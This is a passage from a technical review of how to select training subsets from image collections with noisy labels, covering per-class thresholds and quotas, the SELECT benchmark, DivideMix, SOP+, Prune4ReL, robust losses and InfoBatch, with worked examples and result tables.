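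Ranking each class separately helps more when the errors fall unevenly across classes. Gui and colleagues mislabelled 40% of the images in some CIFAR-10 classes as a similar class, such as trucks as cars, and left the other classes correct. Ranking each class separately raised the share of correct labels in the selected subset from 92.0% to 95.0%. When the errors were spread evenly over all classes, it made almost no difference.

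The imbalance also grows when a network keeps selecting its own training images. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2024) tracked the class sizes in the subset selected from a version of CIFAR-100 with 60% random labels. As training went on, the subset lost images from classes the network found difficult and gained images from easy ones. With fewer images to learn from, the network stayed poor at the difficult classes, so it kept rejecting their images. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in every class, so the selection created the imbalance.

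One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class, as *Foster Adaptivity and Balance in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) proposes. *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) instead rescales the losses within each class before selecting images. Sun and colleagues score images from 0 to 1 and set each class's threshold to its average score, smoothed over epochs. If correct images score 0.9 in a clean class and 0.4 in a noisy one, and mislabelled images score 0.1 in both, a shared threshold of 0.5 discards every image in the noisy class. With the class averages of 0.89 and 0.14 as thresholds, the correct images in both classes are kept.

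Sun and colleagues compared separate thresholds with a shared one on a CIFAR set they built to include outliers. With 50% random errors, separate thresholds gave 62.7% accuracy and a shared one gave 60.9%. With 40% regular errors, the figures were 63.1% and 60.1%.

### Quotas for each class

Separate thresholds make the filter fairer, but a class with 120 correct images still ends up far smaller than one with 990. Controlling the class sizes requires a quota for each class. Gui and colleagues keep slightly less than the share of labels they believe to be correct. For a class with noise rate η, they keep a fraction of the images equal to the larger of 1 − 1.2η and 0.8(1 − η). They can then cut the larger classes down to the size of the smallest, or stop halfway. For the two example classes, the options look like this.

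| Quota | Noisy class (12% correct) | Clean class (99% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of each class, 76% | 760, at least 640 of them mislabelled | 760 |
| Share based on each class's noise rate | 96 | 988 |
| Exact balance | 96 | 96 |
| Halfway between the last two | 96 | 542 |

Exact balance throws away about 900 good images of the clean class. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many images there are. On CIFAR-10 with 40% errors between similar classes, Gui and colleagues reached 90.8% accuracy with exact balance, 91.2% with the halfway quota and 89.2% with no balancing. At 20% errors, exact balance and the halfway quota both gave about 93.1%, and no balancing gave 92.0%. In the 40% test, the largest class of the unbalanced subset was only about twice the size of the smallest, so skipping balancing could reduce accuracy more on a web collection. The method also trained on the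 discarded images without their labels, which makes discarding them less harmful than it would be in ordinary training.

These quotas require a noise rate for every class, and checking 200 images per class gives a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points. Gui and colleagues had no such rates for mini-WebVision, so they assumed 20% noise in every class and kept the 76% of each class with the lowest loss. In the samples that Albert and colleagues checked, only about 70% of the labels were correct, so at least 7% of the images kept were probably mislabelled.

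Instead of discarding images from large classes, one can use those from small classes more often. Wei, Feng and colleagues blend each ordinary batch with one that favours the classes with few selected images. Leaving this out lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4 points in three of their four tests and by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100N. But using images more often also repeats any wrong labels. If the 104 images kept from the noisy class appear nine times as often as the others, so do the 44 mislabelled images among them.

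Equal class sizes are not always the best target either. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) studied how pruning affects the classes on which a network does worst. On clean CIFAR-100 with 10% of the images kept, Dyn-Unc, which scores images by how much their predictions vary, removed whole classes while average accuracy still looked good.

A difficult class may need more images than an easy one. In a simple model, two classes lie on a line as bell curves, one twice as wide as the other, and a classifier separates them at a single point. With equal numbers of examples, the best point misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. With twice as many examples of the wide class, the best point moves and both error rates become 9.1%. Helping the wide class this way raises the average error from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

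For real networks, Vysogorets and colleagues make each class's share proportional to its error rate on a validation set, then choose images at random within the class. If two equally large classes have error rates of 10% and 40% and half the images can stay, the rule keeps 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one. Training on half of CIFAR-100 chosen this way gave 45.4% accuracy on the worst class, compared with 35.8% for the full collection, but average accuracy was just under 6 points lower. *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection for Vision Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also argues, on CIFAR-10, that unequal class budgets can beat equal ones.

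On a web collection, this rule could add hundreds of mislabelled images, because a class may have a high error rate due to wrong labels rather than difficulty. Each class therefore needs filtering before the rule is applied. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) describes filtering first for very small budgets. It uses coverage-centric selection within each class, which removes the hardest images before filling the class's fixed number of places.

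### The SELECT benchmark

Results on the CIFAR sets don't show how much class balance matters on collections as large as ImageNet. *SELECT* (Feuer, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of building such a collection by training a ResNet-50 on each resulting collection and testing it on ImageNet's validation images.

Feuer and colleagues built two of the collections from LAION, a huge set of captioned web pictures. For one, they took each ImageNet training image, found the LAION picture with the most similar CLIP embedding, and gave that picture the same label. For the other, they searched LAION with the class names. They built another collection from OpenImages, a set of pictures with labels checked by paid annotators, by matching its labels to ImageNet's classes.

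| Training collection | Images | Accuracy | Classes with at most 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, expert labels | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 0% |
| LAION, found by image similarity | 0.8 million | 59.6% | 0.2% |
| LAION, found by class name | 1.0 million | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| OpenImages, crowd labels | 1.2 million | 42.3% | 73.4% |

Among the three alternatives in the table, the smallest did best and the human-labelled one did worst. Two collections of AI-generated images did even worse, at 25.2% and 23.7%. Adding more images did not necessarily help. When Feuer and colleagues added the LAION images found by similarity to ImageNet-1K, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, even though the training set roughly doubled.

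They suspected that the many small classes in OpenImages were the cause, and tested this by mixing OpenImages and ImageNet images in different proportions. These runs used a different set-up, in which training on ImageNet alone reached 74.5% and training on OpenImages alone reached 30.0%.

| Share from OpenImages | Images | Classes with at most 500 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.30 million | 0% | 74.5% |
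| 53% | 1.20 million | 0% | 69.2% |
| 71% | 1.39 million | 5% | 57.7% |
| 80% | 0.45 million | 70% | 33.0% |
| 56% | 0.68 million | 75% | 30.4% |
| 100% | 1.23 million | 75% | 30.0% |
| 88% | 1.12 million | 56% | 24.4% |

The most informative comparison is between the blends with 53% and 56% of their images from OpenImages. They have almost the same mixture of sources, but accuracy was 39 points lower in the one where three quarters of the classes were small. That blend also had little more than half as many images as the other, but size alone can hardly explain the gap, since OpenImages on its own had 1.23 million images and did no better. However, the blend with 88% from OpenImages had fewer small classes than OpenImages alone and still did worse.

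Cutting down large classes doesn't solve the problem, because small classes need more images and a quota cannot supply them. In a 100-class version that used only OpenImages, Feuer and colleagues reduced the set from 135,000 to 53,000 images, mostly by removing images from the largest classes. Accuracy fell from 67.7% to 58.2%.

Feuer and colleagues also report that larger classes contained more label noise in the collections of real images. If so, the largest classes would be the safest to cut. But they inferred this from each trained network's precision, the share of images it assigns to a class that belong there, rather than checking labels class by class. Precision tended to be lower for larger classes, with a correlation of −0.35 for the LAION images found by class name, −0.24 for OpenImages and −0.13 for the LAION images found by similarity. A network trained on uneven classes tends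 to choose the large ones too often, which lowers their precision even if every label is right. WebVision's class-by-class audit would allow a direct test of whether noise rises with class size.

The benchmark doesn't show how much of the gap to ImageNet comes from wrong labels, because the source of the images, the noise rate, the class balance and the dataset size all change together. The noise rates are also rough estimates, between 4% and 16% for the LAION sets. Even in the blends, the images added to small classes all come from ImageNet, so the effect of better balance can't be separated from the effect of resembling the test images. The ranking also depends on the test. When Feuer and colleagues adapted the networks to eleven other tasks, the one trained on OpenImages did best, averaging 44.1% against 41.2% for ImageNet-1K.

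One of their experiments holds class size equal. They gave each test picture the label of its nearest neighbours among 1,000 examples per class, using embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet's pictures without labels. Where a class had too few images, they added slightly altered copies of its embeddings. Accuracy was 66.7% with ImageNet's examples, 58.9% with LAION's (found by similarity) and 41.1% with OpenImages'. OpenImages' accuracy was much lower even with the added copies, so near-copies are a poor substitute for new pictures.

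### Choosing the share to keep

When filtering out wrong labels, it seems better to discard somewhat more images than the noise rate. Gui and colleagues varied the safety margin, which is 20% in the formula above. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels moved to the next class, accuracy was 85.2% when they discarded exactly 40% of the images, 89.3% when they discarded 48% and 90.8% when they discarded 52%. With errors between similar classes, a 20% margin worked best. Regular errors are harder to rank correctly, so a wider margin makes sense for them.

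If the aim is to save computing, the number of images to keep depends on how much accuracy each additional image adds, which a few small training runs can estimate. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a careful way to do this for text classification. Each subset of the training data contains the next smaller one and has the same proportion of each category, with at least one example per category. The test labels stay untouched. Control runs give a small subset as many training updates as a larger one, to separate the effect of less data from the effect of less training.

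Suppose training on 10%, 20% and 40% of the images gives accuracies of 60%, 66% and 70%. The first doubling adds 6 points and the second adds 4. If each further doubling adds two thirds as much as the one before, 80% of the images would give about 72.7%, and no amount of similar data would take the network past 78%. Someone could then decide whether the extra 2.7 points are worth twice the computing.

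The forecast for the next doubling is fairly robust, but the estimated limit is not. If the run at 40% had reached 69.5%, the next doubling would still add about 2 points, but the estimated limit would drop to 74.4%. Repeating each run with different random subsets shows how much the results vary. The curve also applies only to the selection rule that produced it. A hard-first rule may fill its small subsets with wrongly labeled images and add clean ones only as the share grows. The gains then may not shrink steadily, and the extrapolation can fail.

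## Fitting the subset to the training method

The best subset also depends on the training method. If a re-labelling method can repair a wrong label during training, that label does little harm. A good subset for such a method can contain many mislabelled images, as long as it also contains the correctly labelled images needed to repair them.

### How DivideMix repairs labels

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) combines small-loss selection with semi-supervised learning, which trains a network on labelled and unlabelled images together. It has five steps and repeats the last four in every epoch.

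1. **Warm-up.** Two networks with different starting parameters train on all the images in the ordinary way, for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on mini-WebVision.
2. **Split.** Each network computes the loss of every image, and the method fits two bell curves to these losses. An image's clean probability *w* is the probability that it belongs to the low-loss curve. Images with *w* of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the others become unlabelled. Each network then trains on the split that the other one produced, as in Co-teaching.
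3. **Refine the kept labels.** The new label is *w* times the given label plus (1 − *w*) times the network's prediction. The method then sharpens this mixture by squaring each entry and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.
4. **Guess the missing labels.** For unlabelled images, the method averages the predictions of both networks and sharpens the average.
5. **Blend and train.** The method blends random pairs of images and their labels, as in mixup, and trains on the blends.

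Suppose a tree frog has the label "bullfrog", and the two networks give "tree frog", "bullfrog" and "tailed frog" the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the split flags the label as wrong, the average is (0.75, 0.15, 0.10), which sharpens to about (0.95, 0.04, 0.02), close to the correct label. If the split misses the error and gives the image a *w* of 0.6, the first network's refined label is (0.32, 0.64, 0.04), or about (0.20, 0.80, 0.00) after sharpening. The label still favors "bullfrog", but with a probability of 0.80 instead of 1.

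The refinement in step 3 matters most when label errors follow a pattern. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels changed to similar classes, DivideMix reached 93.4% accuracy in its best epoch, but only 87.7% without refinement. Such errors also disturb the split, because the networks fit them during warm-up and almost every loss falls close to zero. Li, Socher and Hoi therefore penalise overconfident predictions during warm-up, which spreads the losses out again.

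Outliers are a harder problem, because step 4 assigns a class even to an image that belongs to none of the listed classes, such as a map. On WebVision and Clothing-1M, Li, Socher and Hoi switched off the separate loss for unlabelled images, so these images enter training only as the smaller part of a blend with a labelled image. This probably limits the damage from outliers.

### SOP+ and a correction for each image

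Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, use a single network. Their method, SOP, gives every training image its own correction *s*, a list with one number per class, and trains the network so that

prediction + *s* ≈ label.

For a tree frog labelled "bullfrog", the prediction can stay at (1, 0, 0) if *s* becomes (−1, 1, 0), because the two add up to the label (0, 1, 0). The network can then fit the label without memorising the error.

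If the corrections grew too early, they would absorb correct labels too. SOP therefore builds each entry of *s* from the square of a number that starts near 10⁻⁸. The gradient of a square is proportional to the number itself, so the corrections barely change at first, while the network learns the regular patterns, and later grow only where a mismatch persists.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues proved that a simplified linear version exactly separates wrong labels from the data when *k*²*r* < *N*/(4*μ*). *N* is the number of examples, *k* the number of wrong labels, *r* the number of independent directions in the data, and *μ* a measure of how much single examples stand out, which is at least 1. With 50,000 examples and *r* = 10, this condition allows at most 35 wrong labels. The method also works with far more wrong labels, but the evidence for that comes from experiments.

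SOP+ adds two terms to the loss. One penalizes different predictions on altered copies of the same image, and the other penalizes putting too many images into one class. SOP+ reached 93.2% accuracy when trained on all of the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, while ordinary training of a different, deeper network reached 77.7%.

Re-labelling takes extra time, which makes a small subset more attractive. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured 0.9 hours for ordinary training, 2.1 for SOP+ and 5.4 for DivideMix on the same type of graphics card. If training time is proportional to the number of images, DivideMix on a fifth of the collection would take about 1.1 hours, compared with 0.9 for ordinary training on all of it.

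### Which wrong labels a network can repair

Both methods replace a wrong label with what the network has learned from similar images. Park and colleagues attribute this correction to training the network to give the same prediction for every altered copy of an image. A cropped or recoloured copy of a mislabelled tree frog photo may look much like a copy of a correctly labelled one, so the correct label can spread from one photo to the other.

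They tested this on CIFAR-10N. They trained DivideMix for ten epochs on a random fifth of the images, then measured how many similar images with confident predictions each image had in that fifth. After finishing the training, they sorted all the images into 15 groups by this measure. The share of images that the network assigned to their true class rose strongly with the measure and levelled off once it was high, so confident neighbours beyond the first few add little.

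### Choosing neighbours with Prune4ReL

Park and colleagues built a selection rule, Prune4ReL, on this result. After a warm-up, each image *j* has a confidence *C*ⱼ, the highest probability the network gives to any class. For every image *i* in the collection, the neighbourhood confidence from a subset *S* is

*N*ᵢ(*S*) = Σ_{j∈S, sim(i,j) ≥ τ} sim(*i*, *j*) × *C*ⱼ.

Here sim(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between the embeddings of altered copies of the two images, with 1 as the maximum. Images less similar than the threshold τ do not count as neighbours. The rule looks for the subset of a fixed size that maximises

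Σᵢ tanh(*N*ᵢ(*S*)),

where the sum runs over the whole collection, including the images left out. The function tanh is 0 at 0, 0.76 at 1, 0.96 at 2 and 0.995 at 3. The first fully confident neighbour therefore adds 0.76 to an image's term, the second 0.20 and the third 0.03. These diminishing returns steer the subset away from piling up near-repeats.

The labels affect this score only through the warm-up, so a wrong label does not directly change an image's rank. A second version of the rule uses the labels directly, picking one image from each class in turn.

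Prune4ReL builds the subset by adding one image at a time. For an objective with diminishing returns like this one, always adding the image that raises the total most reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the best possible total. But the published algorithm takes a shortcut. It ranks each candidate only by the gain in the candidate's own term,

tanh(*N*ᵢ + *C*ᵢ) − tanh(*N*ᵢ),

and ignores what the candidate would do for its neighbours. The 63% guarantee requires the full gain, so it does not cover the shortcut.

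Five images show the difference. Images A, B and C are tree frogs, and C has the wrong label "bullfrog". D is a bullfrog and E is a map. The similarity is 0.98 between A and B, and 0.96 between C and each of them. All other pairs fall below the threshold of 0.95.

| Image | Confidence | Own gain, first pick | Own gain, second pick | Own gain, third pick | Full gain, third pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
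| A, tree frog | 0.9 | **0.72** | – | – | – |
| B, tree frog | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 | **0.63** |
| C, tree frog labelled "bullfrog" | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| D, bullfrog | 0.8 | 0.66 | **0.66** | – | – |
| E, map | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.29** | 0.29 |

The algorithm picks A first. This gives B a neighbourhood confidence of 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.88 and C one of 0.86, so the gain from picking either one drops sharply, and the algorithm picks D second. If C enters a larger subset later, A can help correct C's label.

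The shortcut and the full objective agree on the first two picks. The shortcut then picks the map, which has no neighbours, so the earlier picks have not reduced its gain. The full objective would choose B, because B also supports A and C. In a web collection where a quarter of the images are outliers, the shortcut could admit many isolated pictures once every cluster has a few members. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the method on datasets with outliers.

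If the threshold τ is close to 1, hardly any image has neighbours, so the rule selects the most confident images, which are clean but easy. If τ is too low, mislabelled images influence too many others. In tests on CIFAR-100N, 0.95 worked well for every subset size, while 0.93 was best when keeping 80% of the images but weaker for small subsets.

### The error bound and its assumptions

Park and colleagues support the objective with a bound on the share of training images that the final network gets wrong, judged by the true labels:

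error ≤ 2|*S*| × *E* / Σᵢ *N*ᵢ(*S*) + 2*αβ*/(*α* − 1).

*E* is the error of a network trained only on correctly labelled images from *S*. *α* is the average number of neighbours an image in the subset has, and *β* is the average share of neighbours that belong to a different true class. With 10,000 images selected, *E* = 20% and a total neighbourhood confidence of 40,000, the first term is 10%. With *α* = 5 and *β* = 1%, the second is 2.5%. Doubling the total confidence would halve the first term, which is why the rule selects images to maximise that confidence.

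The bound is more a motivation than a guarantee. Its proof assumes that *E* is inversely proportional to the network's confidence. The proof also ends with a sum over only the selected images, while the theorem sums over the whole collection. The sum over the selected images is smaller, so the proof supports a weaker bound than the one stated.

The bigger difficulty for web data is that confident predictions can be wrong. In the loggerhead example, the network may classify all the birds as turtles with high confidence after the warm-up. Each bird then has many neighbours with confident predictions, so Prune4ReL would treat its label as easy to repair, even though those neighbours are all misclassified in the same way.

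### Results against uniform selection

The table compares the class-balanced version of Prune4ReL with uniform selection under both re-labelling methods.

| Collection | Share kept | SOP+, Prune4ReL | SOP+, uniform | DivideMix, Prune4ReL | DivideMix, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, 18% wrong | 20% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, 18% wrong | 80% | 95.3% | 94.8% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
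| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 20% | 84.9% | 81.9% | 83.7% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 80% | 92.9% | 91.8% | 92.4% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | 20% | 52.9% | 46.5% | 39.4% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | 80% | 66.2% | 64.4% | 67.4% | 58.6% |

Prune4ReL scores highest in every row, but its lead on CIFAR-10N is at most 3 points and often less than 1. When a fifth of the noisiest version was kept, uniform selection matched or beat the seven remaining rules under both training methods. A random subset contains the same mixture as the collection, so most mislabelled images in it still have correctly labelled neighbours.

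The lead is larger on CIFAR-100N, where correctly labelled images are scarcer. The class-balance quotas account for 2.7 of the 6.4 points, since Prune4ReL without them reached 50.2% with SOP+ when 20% of the images were kept.

On ImageNet-1K with 20% injected label errors, Prune4ReL with SOP+ reached 30.2%, 44.3%, 53.5% and 60.0% accuracy when keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the images, which is 2.4, 1.8, 0.8 and 0.8 points more than uniform selection. These gains are small, but the selection rule takes little compute because it needs only one warm-up network.

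Park and colleagues also report that Prune4ReL beat the other rules on Clothing-1M, where they kept between 1% and 20% of the images and trained with DivideMix. On mini-WebVision with SOP+, it beat them by up to 2.7%, with 40% of the images kept. The 2.7% is probably a relative gain, since their headline gain of 9.1% is the difference between 48.5% and 52.9% on CIFAR-100N, which is 4.4 points. SOP reaches 76.6% on all of mini-WebVision, so a relative gain of 2.7% on part of it would be about 2 points or less.

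### Similar noise, different repairs

A comparison of three subsets shows most clearly what Prune4ReL adds. Each subset contains a fifth of the CIFAR-10N version with about 18% wrong labels, and all three have nearly the same share of errors. Park and colleagues trained SOP+ on each subset and counted the wrong labels it corrected.

| Rule | Wrong labels in the subset | Share repaired | Wrong labels left, per 10,000 images | Accuracy |
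|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune4ReL | 17.0% | 90.3% | about 165 | 88.1% |
| k-centre | 19.0% | 75.2% | about 470 | 86.3% |
| Forgetting | 17.0% | 61.7% | about 650 | 82.4% |

After training, the subset chosen by forgetting still has four times as many wrong labels as the one chosen by Prune4ReL. The noise rate of a subset is therefore a poor predictor of its value for a re-labelling method.

The repair rate is not an independent cause of the higher accuracy, though, because a better network also repairs more labels. Comparing the repair rate with accuracy on test images is more informative. SOP+ classified Prune4ReL's mislabelled images slightly better than test images, but its accuracy was 11 points lower on k-centre's mislabelled images than on test images, and 21 points lower on forgetting's. Prune4ReL thus selects mostly easy mislabelled images, while the other two rules select hard ones.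 The comparison does not cover uniform selection, whose accuracy of 87.5% was almost as high as Prune4ReL's.

With larger subsets, Prune4ReL keeps nearly all the wrong labels. When it keeps 80% of the images, about 9,000 of the 40,000 labels (22.5%) are wrong, which is roughly every wrong label in the collection. The 10,000 images it dropped were almost all correctly labelled, whereas a filter for wrong labels would have dropped mostly mislabelled ones. Its version without quotas still reached 95.1% accuracy, against 94.8% for uniform selection, so the dropped images must have been largely redundant.

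### The same subsets under ordinary training

The ranking of the rules changes with the training method. The next table gives accuracies on the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels when a fifth of the images are kept. Park and colleagues did not report the accuracy of ordinary training on Prune4ReL's subset.

| Training method | Uniform | Small-loss | Forgetting | Prune4ReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
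| Ordinary training | 58.6% | 70.1% | 71.2% | – |
| DivideMix | 83.2% | 70.3% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| SOP+ | 81.9% | 78.8% | 71.1% | 84.9% |

Under ordinary training, the small-loss subset beat the random one by 11.5 points, because less than 1% of its labels are wrong. With DivideMix, it did 12.9 points worse than the random one. Its images were easy, and it had almost no wrong labels for DivideMix to correct. About 38% of the labels in the forgetting subset are wrong, yet ordinary training did well on it, and SOP+ did no better. Its errors may lie mostly on ambiguous images, where they do less harm but are also harder to correct.

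The training method matters much more than the selection rule. On a random fifth of the images, switching from ordinary training to SOP+ added 23 points, and replacing the random fifth with the one Prune4ReL selected added 3 more. SOP+ on a random 20% of the images also beat ordinary training on a random 80%, which reached 67.5%. Ordinary training would probably have done better if stopped early, because these figures come from the end of 300 epochs, after the network had time to memorise wrong labels.

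Re-labelling does not always beat ordinary training. On CIFAR-100N with a fifth of the images kept, DivideMix reached 39.4% on Prune4ReL's subset, while ordinary training reached 42.2% on the small-loss subset and 43.5% on the forgetting subset. With only 100 images per class, 28% of them mislabelled in the version without quotas, DivideMix's networks may be too inaccurate to guess good labels. SOP+, however, reached 52.9% on the same kind of subset. Someone with few images per class should run a small comparison that includes ordinary training on a filtered subset.

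### Robust losses

A robust loss function is an alternative to re-labelling that leaves the labels unchanged and limits how much a wrong one can influence the network. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) builds on two older ideas, symmetric and asymmetric losses.

A loss *L* is symmetric if its values for all *K* possible labels add up to the same constant for any prediction. The mean absolute error, which sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, has this property. For the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), its values for the three labels are 0.6, 1.6 and 1.8, which add up to 4, as they would for any other prediction over three classes. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its values add up to 4.27 for this prediction and 3.30 for one that gives each class the same probability.

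Symmetry helps because random errors then nearly cancel. Suppose a share η of the labels changes to a random other class. The average loss of a prediction becomes

(1 − η) *L*(true label) + η/(*K* − 1) × [constant − *L*(true label)],

which equals (1 − η*K*/(*K* − 1)) × *L*(true label) plus a constant. As long as the factor in front is positive, the prediction that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean one. With ten classes, this holds up to a noise rate of 90%.

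In practice, networks are hard to train with the mean absolute error. Asymmetric losses only have to meet a weaker condition, that when one label is the most frequent for a kind of picture, the best prediction gives it all the probability. Under cross-entropy, the best prediction instead matches the frequencies of all the labels, including the wrong ones. But an asymmetric loss still fails when the most frequent label is wrong, as it would be for the bird pictures labeled as loggerhead turtles.

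### Accuracies on mini-WebVision

The most accurate recent results on mini-WebVision come from changing the training method and using all 66,000 images. *ChronoSelect* (2025) reached 80.3%. It condenses past predictions for two differently altered copies of each image into four running averages per copy, ordered from oldest to newest. If the loss on the given label falls from each average to the next for both copies, the method treats the label as reliable when the copies' predicted classes also agree, and as less reliable when they don't. Otherwise, it ignores the label and only trains two networks to make similar predictions for the image.

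| Method | Network | WebVision validation | ImageNet validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOP (2022) | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 76.6% | 69.1% |
| DivideMix (2020) | two Inception-ResNet-v2 networks | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| *ChronoSelect* (2025) | two-branch Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary training, in Hu and Ma | ResNet-50 | 65.5% | 61.4% |
| Robust loss (BEF), in Hu and Ma (2026) | ResNet-50 | 72.2% | 68.6% |

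These figures can't be ranked directly because the training setups differ. Hu and Ma's best loss, BEF, is 8 points behind *ChronoSelect*, but it trains a single, different network. BEF is better compared with ordinary training of the same network, which it beat by 6.7 points. *ChronoSelect* leads DivideMix by 3 points with the same architecture, but it trained for 50 epochs rather than 100 and used a different optimiser, so the lead may not come entirely from how it treats labels.

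Comparisons between methods also depend on the training and test images. The AUM filter's 80.2% accuracy, from training on about 100,000 images, is about the same as *ChronoSelect*'s result on 66,000 images from the same 50 classes. SOP almost matches DivideMix on WebVision's validation images but trails it by 6 points on ImageNet's, so the choice of test set can considerably change the size of a lead.

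Clothing-1M allows a somewhat better comparison, because DivideMix, SOP and BEF all start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. DivideMix beat the ordinary training reported in its own paper by 5.6 points (74.8% against 69.2%), SOP by 4.4 (73.5% against 69.1%) and BEF by 2.0 (70.0% against 68.0%). DivideMix trains two networks and averages their predictions, so some of its lead comes from the second network.

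*ChronoSelect* also gives evidence that doubtful images, which a strict filter would discard, can improve training. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong in ways that depended on the image, training on everything with ordinary cross-entropy gave 83.5% accuracy. Training only on images whose labels the method fully trusted gave 94.1%. Adding the distrusted images without their labels raised this to 94.7%, and adding the uncertain ones, with their labels and a more robust loss, raised it to 96.8%.

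## Choosing once or choosing again during training

Most of the selection rules described so far use static selection, which chooses a subset before the main training begins and trains the network on the same images in every epoch. Dynamic selection chooses a new subset during training, usually once per epoch. RHO-LOSS does so at every step, picking a tenth of each large batch.

A subset chosen once keeps its wrong labels throughout training. In a random 30% of CIFAR-100N, about 6,000 of the 15,000 images have wrong labels, and a network trained on that subset for 200 epochs trains on each of them 200 times, which is enough to memorise them. With a new random 30% in every epoch, each epoch still contains about 6,000 wrong labels, but each image is used only about 60 times. The network can also learn from all of the roughly 30,000 correctly labelled images instead of 9,000. After ten epochs,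 97% of the collection has appeared at least once.

Dynamic selection saves computing but not storage, because any image may be needed in a later epoch. It also doesn't produce a smaller set that people could check by hand or reuse for another network.

### Random subsets redrawn every epoch

Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning*, tested the simplest dynamic rule, which draws a new random subset before each epoch. On ImageNet-1K, a ResNet-18 trained on 10% of the images per epoch reached 66% accuracy, 11 points better than the next-best pruning method and 3.5 points worse than training on the full dataset. With 1% per epoch, it reached 47%, compared with 18% for the next-best method.

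One version of random redrawing never repeats an image until it has used all the others. This is the same as training on the whole collection for fewer epochs, since 200 epochs on 10% of the images add up to 20 full passes. The learning rate has to shrink over the shorter run. On CIFAR-10 with 10% per epoch, Okanovic and colleagues got 91.7% accuracy with a schedule that fitted the shorter run, but only 83.9% when they cut a full-length schedule short. A dynamic rule should therefore have to beat a well-tuned short training run, which is much harder than beating a static random subset. Okanovic and colleagues also report that random redrawing was the most robust pruning method they tested on noisy labels.

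### InfoBatch

Early dynamic rules, such as those in *Accelerating Deep Learning with Dynamic Data Pruning* (2021), scored images by their loss and dropped the low scorers outright. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *InfoBatch*, drop them at random and correct for the missing ones. Their method has five steps:

1. Record each image's loss whenever the network trains on it. Training computes the loss anyway, so this costs almost nothing. Before the first epoch, every image has a score of 1.
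2. Before each epoch, compute the mean of the latest recorded losses.
3. Keep every image whose loss is at or above the mean, and drop each of the others with probability *r*, normally 0.5.
4. Multiply the gradients of the low-loss images that stay by 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5.
5. In the last eighth of the epochs, train on the whole collection.

If four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.2, the mean is 0.7, and the fourth image always stays because its loss is above the mean. Each of the other three stays half the time and counts double when it does, so its average weight is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as in ordinary training.

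InfoBatch copes with wrong labels far better than rules that simply keep the images with the highest loss, because of step 4. Suppose that 40 of 100 images are mislabelled, and that all the mislabelled ones are above the mean loss and all the correct ones below it. A rule that keeps the 40 images with the highest loss trains only on wrong labels. InfoBatch keeps the 40 mislabelled images and about 30 of the correct ones, so 57% of the labels in its subset are wrong. But the 30 correct images count as 60, so the wrong labels have 40% of the total weight, as in the full collection. Gradient-norm selection with a similar correction also stayed close to uniform selection in tests by Mindermann and colleagues.

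InfoBatch's correction restores the balance of the noisy collection, including its wrong labels. InfoBatch should therefore perform about as well as training on every image and be similarly prone to memorising wrong labels. On CIFAR-100N, which contains human labelling errors, InfoBatch discarded 30% of the images and reached 56.1% accuracy, the same as training on all of them.

Qin, Wang and colleagues also give a general argument against dropping low scorers outright. If the scores are meaningful, dropping those images must change the average direction in which the collection pushes the network. Otherwise the dropped images would push in the same average direction as the whole collection, and training on them alone would work just as well, which contradicts the reason for dropping them.

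In their tests on clean CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 trained on all the images reached 80.6% accuracy. Training on random subsets redrawn each epoch gave 79.7%. Dropping only low-loss images gave 79.9%, which rose to 80.3% with the rescaling and to 80.6% with the final full epochs as well. The choice of images mattered little, since accuracy was still 80.5% when they dropped a third of the images at random but kept the rescaling and the full epochs.

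Rescaling can make training unstable if the learning rate is already near its limit. If InfoBatch skips 40% of the images, the remaining steps act as if the learning rate were about 1.67 times higher. Accuracy fell when *r* was above 0.6. With moderate settings, InfoBatch skipped 40% of the training on ImageNet-1K, added only about ten seconds of computation over 90 epochs, and reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for full training.

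### SeTa's sliding window

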